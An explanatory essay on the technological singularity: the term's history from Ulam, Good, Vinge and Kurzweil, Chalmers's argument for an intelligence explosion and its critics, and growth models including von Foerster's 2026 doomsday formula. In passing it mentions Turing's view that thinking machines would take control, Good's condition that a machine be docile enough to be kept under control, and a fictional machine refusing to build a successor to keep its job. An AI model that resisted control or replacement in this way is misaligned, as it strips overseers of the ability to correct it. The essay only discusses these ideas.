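# The technological singularity: the idea of AI-driven change too fast to predict or control, and its use in public debate

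## What the singularity means and where the idea came from

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point or period when artificial intelligence (AI) drives change too fast for people to predict or control. Since 2025 several technology executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, have said it has begun, but many researchers say it has not.

Some of this disagreement is about facts, and some arises because people use the word "singularity" in different senses. A person who says that the singularity has begun may mean that technology keeps getting faster, that nobody can foresee what happens once machines are cleverer than people, or that AI has started to improve itself in a runaway loop. These claims have separate histories, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

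### Von Neumann, Ulam and Good

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because its value tends to infinity. For example, as x falls towards zero through the positive numbers, 1/x grows past any limit, and at zero it has no value. A formula can break down in this way without any corresponding event in the physical world.

The earliest known use of "singularity" to describe human history is in an obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who created much of game theory and did early work on electronic computing. He died in February 1957, and his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote the long tribute *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. In it, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how technology and the human way of life were changing ever faster. The change seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the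 history of the race", after which human affairs as people know them could not go on.

Later writers have relied heavily on that one sentence. It is Ulam's summary of an undated conversation, and it doesn't make clear which of the two men chose the word "singularity". It doesn't mention thinking machines. The idea is only that change has been speeding up and, if it keeps doing so, seems bound to lead to something strange.

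The term does suit the idea, though. Both men would have known "essential singularity" from the theory of functions of complex numbers, where it means a point near which a function's values do not approach any limit, not even infinity. On the next page Ulam describes von Neumann's political forecasting, which drew on an enormous knowledge of history, as "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it is first known, but it cannot extend the function to a singularity.

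The idea of a runaway loop has a different origin. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, traces the worry behind it to Alan Turing, who argued in 1951 that machines, once they began to think, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and probably take control. The British statistician I. J. Good described the loop in 1959. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined it as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, in a process he named an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would be left far behind.

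Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often leave out this condition when they quote the passage. For instance, the philosopher David Chalmers ends his quotation just before it in *The Singularity* (2010).

Good also guessed that the first such machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", a description that fits the kind of AI that now leads the field. He declined to guess about later machines because ultraintelligent machines would design them, and he saw no way of knowing what principles those designers would use.

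### Vinge's black hole and Kurzweil's curves

Physicists had meanwhile adopted the word too. A dying star above a certain mass collapses into a black hole, from which not even light escapes. According to the SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry, theoretical models put all of the mass in a vanishingly small volume where gravity approaches infinity, so the mathematician's singularity has a location in space. Brand (1999), in *The Singularity*, quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking as saying that the laws of science fail there, and with them the ability to predict the future. The event horizon surrounds the singularity and is the boundary beyond which an outside observer sees nothing.

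The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge applied this picture to technology. He first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982, and published the idea in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In the passage, reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He had run into the problem as a novelist. He complained that a writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress, or the world of the story would no longer make sense to anyone.

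Ten years later he turned the image into an argument, in an essay for a symposium that NASA sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise:

- engineers build computers that are superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as one such mind;
- links between people and computers grow so close that the users themselves count as superhuman;
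- biologists improve the human brain.

So AI was one route among several, and he thought that enhancing people might well be the easier one.

Vinge based his expectation of an upheaval on an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can try out possibilities in their heads. A mind that ran such trials even faster would outpace humans as humans outpace other animals. Vinge called this event a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

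Vinge also explained how his view differed from von Neumann's. He read von Neumann as still thinking of normal progress, whereas he considered the superhuman mind essential to the singularity. He also described what would happen if he was wrong. Engineers would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, hardware performance would level off early in the twenty-first century, and people would have very powerful machines that never developed minds of their own. He thought later generations might remember this period as a golden age, and also as the end of progress.

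The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a mass audience and attached it to a different claim. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) complains that people expect the future to resemble the past. His law holds that technology grows exponentially, multiplying by a constant factor in each equal period of time, because engineers use the products of one stage to build the next. He grants that any single technology follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a levelling off, but argues that overall growth continues as new technologies replace old ones. When vacuum tubes stopped getting faster and cheaper, for example, engineers moved to transistors, and computing power kept growing. He counts five such stages, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and expects a sixth technology to take over when integrated circuits reach their limits.

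Kurzweil also argues that the rate of exponential growth itself rises, because success attracts investment, which speeds up the work. He estimates that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) forecast human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. His article *Reinventing humanity*, published in *The Futurist* in 2006, defines the singularity as "a future period" in which technological change is so fast and far-reaching that it alters human life irreversibly. In this account, people merge with their machines. The book's sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), kept both forecasts.

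The law has two weaknesses. First, it doesn't produce a singularity in the mathematical sense, because an exponential curve, or even an exponential of an exponential, is finite on every date. Kurzweil accepts this and says that his singularity only looks infinite from a limited point of view. The more important weakness is that the trend may not continue. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his forecasts, Kurzweil takes the trend as proof that the singularity is inevitable. It has held through five successive kinds of computing hardware, which is impressive but doesn't guarantee that it will hold for a sixth. The physicist Theodore Modis goes further and argues that no real growth process stays exponential, so what Kurzweil takes for the start of the explosion could be the middle of one large S-curve.

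### Three claims under one name

By 2007, people were mixing up the meanings of "singularity" so badly that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky complained of "Singularity paste". He separated three schools of thought (Yudkowsky, 2007). Accelerating change is Kurzweil's claim that technology feeds on itself and speeds up. The event horizon is Vinge's claim that people cannot foresee a future shaped by greater-than-human minds. The intelligence explosion is Good's loop, in which intelligent machines design better ones. The modest forms of these claims support one another, but none implies another.

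Kurzweil's acceleration could continue without any machine smarter than a person. Suppose that for the next fifty years human engineers, using computers as tools, make chips, solar panels and gene sequencing cheaper at an ever faster rate. Progress would follow Kurzweil's curves, and forecasters could use them to predict the next decade, but no AI would have built a better AI. Vinge did not count this as a singularity. He wrote that without superhuman minds, people would merely get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

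Chess shows on a small scale how a machine can be unpredictable without speeding up technology or improving itself. Yudkowsky points out that a person would have to play at Deep Blue's level to predict its next move, and hardly anyone could, since it defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov. Yet Deep Blue designed no successor, and technology in general did not advance faster because of it. If a machine had the same advantage over people in every field, but was enormously expensive to build and could find no way to improve its own design, Vinge would be right that the future becomes unpredictable, but Good would be wrong that such a machine would lead to ever more intelligent ones.

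Good's loop could run for a while and then stop. Suppose AI systems take over writing AI software, and for eighteen months each version produces a better one in less time than the last, until they have got all they can out of the existing chips. If the systems only wrote software, and people had set the tests it must pass, engineers might forecast the stopping point quite well. Meanwhile, work on farms, in hospitals and on building sites might continue at its old pace.

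The strong forms of these claims contradict each other. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Extending it past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099 contradicts Vinge's claim that nobody can see that far ahead. It also contradicts the strong version of Good's claim, because superhuman designers would make progress much faster than Moore's law predicts. Yudkowsky concluded that a person cannot simply believe in "the singularity" and accept all of these claims.

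The names fit the claims better than they fit the people. Vinge's essay includes Good's loop, since he expected superhuman minds to create still smarter ones at shorter and shorter intervals. Good, in turn, thought the designs of later machines were impossible to guess. The two differ in which part of the story they emphasize.

Chalmers sorts uses of the term another way, by the strength of the claim. In the loose sense, ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences. In what he calls the core sense, there is an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. For the strict sense, he assumes that AI designers need two years of their own working time to double the speed of computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months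 and the next three. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … comes to four, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers does not expect this to happen, because physics limits speed and energy, but he argues that a process that follows the pattern only part of the way could still take machines far beyond human ability in a short time.

Academic writers have mostly settled on the core sense. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), for example, treat "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" as two names for one chain of events. People still use the loose sense in public debate, which makes the claim that "the singularity has begun" easy to defend. Kurzweil defines the singularity as a period, which can begin without attracting much notice. Vinge defines it as the point where existing models fail, so anyone who announces it and then confidently explains what will happen next contradicts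 part of their own claim.

### The vocabulary of the present debate

Good and Vinge wrote about intelligent machines in general. The argument now concerns one kind of machine, and it needs a few technical terms.

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, often many billions. It takes an input, such as a question, and uses those numbers to calculate an output, such as an answer. Developers produce the numbers by training the model rather than writing them by hand. They run the model on a vast quantity of examples or practice tasks, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers a little at a time so that the outputs improve. Compute is the computing power available to train and run AI systems, which in practice means specialised chips and the electricity to run them. Developers can make better AI by using more compute or by finding better algorithms, which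 get more out of the same chips.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A benchmark measures performance on its own tasks, and it is often hard to tell from a high score how well a model will do other work.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that can do all or almost all of the intellectual work that an ordinary adult can do, but writers set very different standards for it. Chalmers asks for a system at least as intelligent as an average human. Kurzweil's forecast for 2029, quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace*, is of an AI that can "do everything that any human being can do", a standard that no single person meets.

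A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Chalmers says it should be at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. Speed alone might not be enough. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs much faster, from a "strong" kind that differs in quality. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight.

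Recursive self-improvement is AI doing part or all of the work of building better AI, which then does that work better still. It comes in degrees. A model that writes some of its successor's code is a weak case, even if people choose the goals, run the experiments and check the results. An intelligence explosion is a rapid, accelerating rise in AI capability caused by recursive self-improvement. Because the rise must accelerate, recursive self-improvement can happen without an explosion. For example, if the first generation of AI makes its successor 10 percent better, that successor manages a further 5 percent, the next one 2.5 percent, and so on, the total improvement levels off at about 21 percent.

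An intelligence explosion would be a change in AI itself. The technological singularity is a claim about human affairs as a whole, so it also requires the new capability to reach firms, governments and households and change them faster than people can predict or control.

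## The argument from smarter machines to an intelligence explosion

Good needed two sentences to get from a clever machine to an intelligence explosion. Set out as numbered steps, his inference runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
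4. Each better machine could design a better one in its turn.
5. So there would be an intelligence explosion.

Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine includes the ability to design machines, which makes the first three steps of his argument nearly true by definition. He still has to show that somebody will build such a machine, and he argues this only briefly. The British scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied, without explaining the figure, that engineers who could build a machine that intelligent could probably make it ultraintelligent for twice the money.

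Chalmers supplies a step missing from Good's text, from one better machine to a whole series. If people designed the first machine, its design is within human ability. The machine is a better designer than people are, so it can produce something better than the best that people can produce, and therefore better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor. Even if this reasoning holds, the gains could shrink at each step.

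Good also moves from what the machine "could" do to what "would" happen. He mentions a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job, and answers that the machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. That may be true of a machine that fears for its job, but it doesn't address a machine that has no wish to change or a government that forbids the work.

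### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers rewrote the argument in 2010 so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He writes "AI" for AI of at least human level, "AI+" for AI more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. His premises are:

1. Equivalence: before long, there will be AI.
2. Extension: soon after there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. Amplification: soon after there is AI+, there will be AI++.

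"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument is much more cautious about dates than most writing on the singularity. Each premise also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war, a legal ban, or a machine that preferred not to have successors would count. The definition has to be this narrow because, if a defeater were anything that prevents superintelligence, Chalmers would only be saying that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it.

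He offers two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to do it faster. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, which lets him set aside whether such a system would be conscious. Neither argument is much help in predicting when human-level AI will arrive. In 2010 he put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised if it came within thirty years.

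Whether the extension premise holds depends on how people build the first AI. Some methods of producing human-level intelligence can't be improved to produce anything more intelligent. Biological reproduction is one, since getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation may be another, because a perfect copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning looks more promising, because engineers can usually improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. An opponent could reply that human-level intelligence happens to be the highest possible, or the highest that humans can create. Chalmers finds that implausible, and it would be an odd coincidence.

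The argument depends mostly on amplification, which Chalmers supports with what he calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people score 100 on some scale of intelligence and the best machine they can build scores 110. Because this machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designers, the thesis implies that the best machine it can build is at least 10 percent more intelligent than the best that people can build, so it would score at least 121. The next would score at least 133, and the forty-ninth machine in the line would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as a person.

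A small departure from proportionality, repeated over many generations, is enough to turn an explosion into a plateau. If the first gain is still 10 percent but each later gain is one-twentieth smaller than the one before, the machines improve by 10 percent, then 9.5, then about 9. Their scores keep rising but never pass about seven times the human level.

Chalmers calls the thesis the most crucial assumption in the argument and says that denying it may be an opponent's best move. He also points out that if a hundred steps are enough to reach superintelligence, the thesis only has to hold for those hundred steps. When he replied to 26 commentaries on the paper in 2012, he was mildly disappointed that none of them had concentrated on the thesis.

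### Can intelligence rise on a single scale?

The result of the worked example depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Taking the logarithm of each score turns 100, 110 and 121 into 2, 2.04 and 2.08. The machines are the same, but the second gain is now proportionately smaller than the first, so the thesis fails. Chalmers accepts that some such rescaling will almost always break the argument. He asks only for a measure that fits people's intuitive sense of what "far more intelligent" means. That is reasonable, but intuition gives little help in deciding whether one superhuman machine is 10 percent or 5 percent more intelligent than another.

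Some critics deny that intelligence is a single thing that can be measured. Psychologists speak of general intelligence mainly because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, but the same correlations need not hold among machines. Chalmers therefore gives a version of the argument that does not mention intelligence. It requires an ability that can be used to improve itself. His example is programming, since a better programmer may be able to write a program that programs even better. The argument also requires that sufficient gains in programming ability lead to gains in some other ability people care about, such as scientific reasoning. If both conditions hold, programming ability grows explosively and the other ability rises with it.

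This version is easier to defend but supports a weaker conclusion, since programming skill could grow explosively without any gain in wisdom. Chalmers thinks the link is more plausible for science than for happiness, and he treats the strength of such correlations as an open question.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who wrote the Keras software library, raised a more fundamental objection in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. In a summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he calls intelligence "situational". He argues that a brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. In his view, most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in civilisation, and people are currently limited by their environment rather than their brains. If so, building a better artificial brain would not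 cause an intelligence explosion, because it would not remove the main limit on intelligence. According to Mind Matters (2018), Chollet expects intelligence to keep increasing as civilisation and AI advance, but at a linear pace, as he thinks other scientific achievements do.

In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a wider ability to solve problems with the help of things such as tools. Someone with Einstein's brain, born twelve thousand years ago, would not have discovered relativity. Human intelligence has barely changed over recorded history, while techne has grown enormously.

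Yudkowsky replied to Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Chollet had mocked believers in an intelligence explosion for treating intelligence as a superpower that lets its owner reshape the world. Yudkowsky answers that this is a good description of how humans look to a chimpanzee. Chimpanzees share much of our environment, but no amount of human culture would turn one into an engineer. He concludes that brains matter as well as surroundings, even if surroundings explain most of the difference between 1517 and 2017.

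Chollet also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats any other on average across all possible problems. On that view, general intelligence cannot exist. A forum reply, *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that the theorem matters only if all possible data are equally likely. The physical universe has regularities, and a machine only has to outperform people in this universe, so the theorem does not seem to be a valid objection.

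A narrower version of the rest of Chollet's case still holds. A machine can learn from the same books and use the same tools as people, so it starts with much of civilisation's stored intelligence. But Good compared his machine with individuals, and designing a modern computer chip takes a whole industry, with laboratories, suppliers and decades of know-how. A machine could be cleverer than every chip engineer and still be unable to replace the industry. The obvious answer is to run many copies of it, and Chalmers notes that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff discussed a "population explosion" of artificial researchers in 1985. That may well work, but the argument then depends on how clever each copy is, how well the copies work together and what equipment they have.

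### Does a cleverer machine design better machines?

Chalmers gives a single comparison as evidence that design ability keeps pace with intelligence. He says Turing's design capacity differed from an average human's by a relatively small amount, yet Turing could design a computer while the average human could design nothing of importance.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, thinks that this example doesn't support the argument. Chalmers needs to show that more *intelligence* brings more design ability, but he compares two people's *design* abilities. Thorstad says that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but far worse at designing intelligent systems. The example doesn't support the version of the argument without intelligence either, because it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything or that the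 gap between Turing and an average person was small.

Thorstad is right about the example, but the wider claim doesn't depend on it, because AI developers can train directly for design ability instead of relying on it to come with general intelligence. They need an AI that is good at AI research, even if it is poor at many other things.

Such an AI might still lack something that self-improvement requires. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose that the missing requirement is self-reference. They start from von Neumann, who asked in the late 1940s how a machine could build a copy of itself. He concluded that machines below a critical level of complexity can build only simpler things, while machines above it can build others as complex as themselves or more so, and the process can become "explosive". To reproduce, a machine needs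 a working mechanism and a description of that mechanism.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a similar threshold applies to large language models, which generate text. To keep improving itself without outside help, a system would need an adequate description of its own workings and the ability to simulate and change them. Such a program is mathematically possible, because a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can obtain its own full text and compute with it, much as some short programs print their own text. The theorem doesn't show that any existing model does this, and they found only "quasi-introspection" in current ones.

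The paper collects some discouraging results. In the Self-Refine method, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, but the gains stop after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, models often fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites the code through which it uses a language model, still depends on benchmarks and scoring rules that people supply.

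These failures fit the proposed threshold, but they also fit the simpler explanation that the systems can't reliably tell whether a change is an improvement. A complete self-description wouldn't necessarily fix that, since Zhang and colleagues prove that no general procedure can decide in every case whether a modification is an improvement. They offer introspection only as a "candidate necessary condition" for complete, autonomous self-improvement, and Good's argument requires less than that. Human engineers have been improving AI for decades without being able to simulate their own brains. An AI that designed its successor as an engineer designs a product, and tested the result on outside tasks, would be doing what Good described. So the threshold, if there is one, would limit systems that work entirely alone but wouldn't obviously stop a loop that includes tests, data and people.

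### Does each step make room for the next?

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He mainly doubts that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate through several orders of magnitude, and he gives five reasons.

- An extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and this growth claim is extraordinary.
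- Good ideas become harder to find. Research is like fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back. The easy ones go first.
- One bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a computation without limit and can't touch the rest, the whole runs at most ten times faster.
- Growth runs into physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
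- Intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the resources that go into it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

Chalmers's evidence looks thin against this list. The Turing example is a single observation from the start of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. Thorstad readily accepts that proportionality held then, but that is little evidence that it continued to hold.

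Chalmers had answered some of this in advance. He calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle internal to AI, but argues that a 10 percent gain in ability would probably bring breakthroughs that make the next gain well over 10 percent. As Thorstad says, this mostly restates the proportionality thesis. Chalmers has a better fallback: a modest rise in intelligence together with a large rise in speed would have some of the same effects as an explosion. But this is a real concession, because by his definitions an increase in speed alone does not count as an increase in intelligence, so a very fast machine of roughly human quality would not be the AI++ of his conclusion.

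Thorstad's five reasons are not equally strong. The bottleneck argument allows a tenfold speed-up in his own example, which would be a very large change in the pace of AI research even if it were not an explosion. The pond argument leaves out how many people are fishing. AI researchers would add to the number of fishers as well as use up the fish, and which effect is larger depends on rates that have to be measured.

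His last reason has the same problem of scales. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. But chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, in which equal gaps in rating stand for equal ratios of expected results. A player 400 points ahead should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player 800 points ahead about a hundred. So when a program's rating rises linearly, the ratio of its expected score to a fixed opponent's rises exponentially.

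More recent evidence is also less one-sided. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider two cases. Progress will be slow if each equal gain in capability takes ten times as much effective computing power as the last, but exponential if capability grows in proportion to that power. They think it is unknown which case holds, but they cite the International AI Safety Report's finding of faster gains across many benchmarks in recent years as a sign that capability has lately grown faster than linearly over time. They also accept Thorstad's point that sustained runaway growth is a strong assumption, and they expect growth in any finite system to slow eventually, though they don't know when.

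The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more detailed case than Chalmers's in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He treats the rate of improvement as skilled design effort divided by the difficulty of making further progress, which he calls "recalcitrance". An explosion needs effort to stay high while difficulty stays low. Bostrom describes several ways difficulty might fall. For instance, an AI that had learned from a small collection of texts could quickly improve by reading the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad finds each of these stories plausible on its own. However, an AI can read the Library of Congress only once, and nothing in the example suggests that another gain of the same size would follow.

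Thorstad shows that philosophers haven't established the proportionality thesis, which leaves a serious gap in the argument. He doesn't show that the thesis is false over the range that matters, and he doesn't claim that an explosion is physically impossible. His low estimate depends heavily on how implausible one finds explosive growth before looking at any evidence. Chalmers claims only that there is a good initial case for an explosion. He thinks the most likely obstacle is that people or machines will choose not to go on.

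### One project or a whole society

Even if each generation of AI does build a better one, the argument doesn't establish where this would happen. A single laboratory might repeat the process in private and get far ahead of everyone else, or the improvements might spread as they appear and speed up the whole economy.

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this at length on a shared blog in 2008. Robin Hanson, an economist, began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which would find a set of tools good at improving one another, develop them in secret and then take over much of the economy. He thought investors should be sceptical. Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory invented the computer mouse in the 1960s, had tried something similar by using his team's own tools to build better ones. Other people took up the laboratory's excellent ideas, but it never gained a large lead over everyone else.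 Hanson expected AI to follow the same pattern, because useful intelligence would consist of many pieces of knowledge and technique from many sources. Firms would trade and copy these, so no project could get far ahead by working alone.

Yudkowsky thought that past economic growth was a poor guide because the human brains behind it had stayed the same, whereas an AI could improve its own design. A few deep insights into how to build minds could then matter more than a large stock of traded knowledge, and one project could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one before anyone had time to copy it. In his 2017 reply to Chollet, he pointed to Go-playing programs, which had recently made a sudden leap in ability without recursive self-improvement. He therefore saw recursion as only one possible cause of such a jump.

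Experience since then lends some support to Hanson's view that progress comes mostly from small improvements. Genewein and colleagues report that AI algorithms have become roughly three times more efficient each year, mainly through many small changes rather than a few great breakthroughs. It is harder to say what would happen once AI systems made most of these changes themselves. A laboratory that found thousands of them in a month, and published none, might still make the sudden, local leap in capability that Yudkowsky expected.

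In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) go further than Hanson and call the picture of one giant mind improving itself "almost certainly wrong". They argue that human intelligence is already a property of groups. Their examples of earlier "intelligence explosions" include language, which let each generation build on the last, and writing, law and bureaucracy, which stored and coordinated knowledge on a scale no individual could manage. A Sumerian scribe keeping grain accounts didn't understand the economy they helped to run. Each time, the group's intelligence grew while individual brains stayed much the same. They expect the next explosion to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

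Evans and colleagues draw their experimental evidence from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They report that two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, produce something like a debate among different points of view. When the researchers strengthened this pattern, the models' accuracy improved. The pattern appeared when developers rewarded base models only for correct answers, not for arguing with themselves.

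This is good evidence that debate helps reasoning, but weaker evidence against a single dominant AI, because the whole debate takes place inside one model, which one company can own and copy. Good would presumably have called such a model a machine. Chalmers's argument also works for a group, since it requires only that each system, whatever its parts, can build a better one. The historical examples do challenge the assumption that the gains must come from better individual minds, but they don't settle how fast the gains would come. Evans and colleagues write that the intelligence explosion "is already here", but they point to new forms of collaboration and don't show the accelerating rise in capability that the term usually implies.

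Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: larger versions of existing systems, new kinds of AI, recursive self-improvement, and collectives of AI agents. Several could operate at once. They estimate that better chips, more spending and better algorithms together increase effective computing power about tenfold each year. If that continued for ten years, a developer who can run one copy of an AI today could run ten billion, more than one for every living person. They present this as an extrapolation with large uncertainties.

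On that picture, much would change even if no AI ever designed a smarter one, because existing abilities would become cheap and plentiful. The report therefore suggests that the arrival of human-level AI might be better thought of as the start of a series of upheavals, as AI advanced one field of science and technology after another, than as one great step. It makes this claim tentatively and doesn't rule out accelerating progress. But the claim weakens the link between Chalmers's premises and the singularity, since society could change radically even if the amplification premise were false, and could still face the consequences one at a time if it were true.

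## The mathematics of growth that runs away

In Chalmers's argument, each machine is a fixed proportion better than its designer, so a line of machines might score 100, 110, 121 and so on. The argument doesn't specify how long each step takes. If every machine takes two years to build the next, the scores grow exponentially, like savings at a fixed rate of interest, and never reach a mathematical singularity. Growth runs away only if later machines improve by larger proportions or arrive at shorter intervals.

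### One equation and three kinds of growth

A common way to model an intelligence explosion is with this equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A measures AI capability, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. The constant k sets the overall pace. The growth exponent, r, sets how strongly capability feeds back into progress. When A doubles, progress becomes 2^r times as fast.

Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 1 a year. With r = 1, the speed of progress is proportional to capability, and A grows as e^t, doubling every 0.69 years. With r = 0.5, doubling capability makes progress only 1.41 times as fast. The solution is A = (1 + t/2)², which grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last, with the first taking 0.83 years and the second 1.17. With r = 1.5, doubling capability makes progress 2.83 times as fast, and the solution is A = (1 − t/2)^(−2).

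| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 1.5 years | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 1.8 years | 3.61 | 6.05 | 100 |
| 2 years | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

In the last column, A passes 10,000 about a week before the end of the second year. Its first doubling takes 0.59 years, the second 0.41 and the third 0.29. Each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the one before, so infinitely many of them fit into exactly two years. Growth reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the exponent is greater than 1.

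The date is very sensitive to the exponent. In this example the singularity comes after 1/(r − 1) years, which is two years for r = 1.5, ten years for r = 1.1 and a hundred for r = 1.01. A researcher who measured r as 1.1, give or take 0.1, could only say that the singularity was at least five years away and might never come. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a model in which improvements arrive at random times. If the exponent is certainly above 1 but could be arbitrarily close to it, the average wait is infinite, because the slowest cases dominate the average.

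In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that a standard economic model of research reduces to the same equation once AI supplies all the research labour and the stock of chips stays fixed. The equation is much older than his paper and has already produced one famous forecast.

### A date for infinity

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in *Science* with the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population down, as it does with fruit flies in a bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that people are different because they communicate and cooperate, so that a larger population is better at keeping its members alive and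 grows faster in proportion to its size. In terms of the equation above, their fit gave a growth exponent of about 2. The published formula was

N = 179 billion / τ^0.99

where N is world population and τ is the number of years left until 2026.87. That decimal falls on about 13 November. The precision was not serious, since the fit had a margin of five and a half years either way, and Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, explains that the day was a joke: it was von Foerster's birthday.

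The table compares the formula with the population figures in Infoplease's *Total Population of the World by Decade, 1950-2050*. Other series differ from these by a percent or two.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.04 |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.08 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.79 |

For three decades, the world's population was higher than the formula predicted. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby, who wrote about the forecast, published an article titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The historian Alan MacEachern, cited in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), says that the formula was more accurate than most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s, and that population began to fall below its predictions in about 1993.

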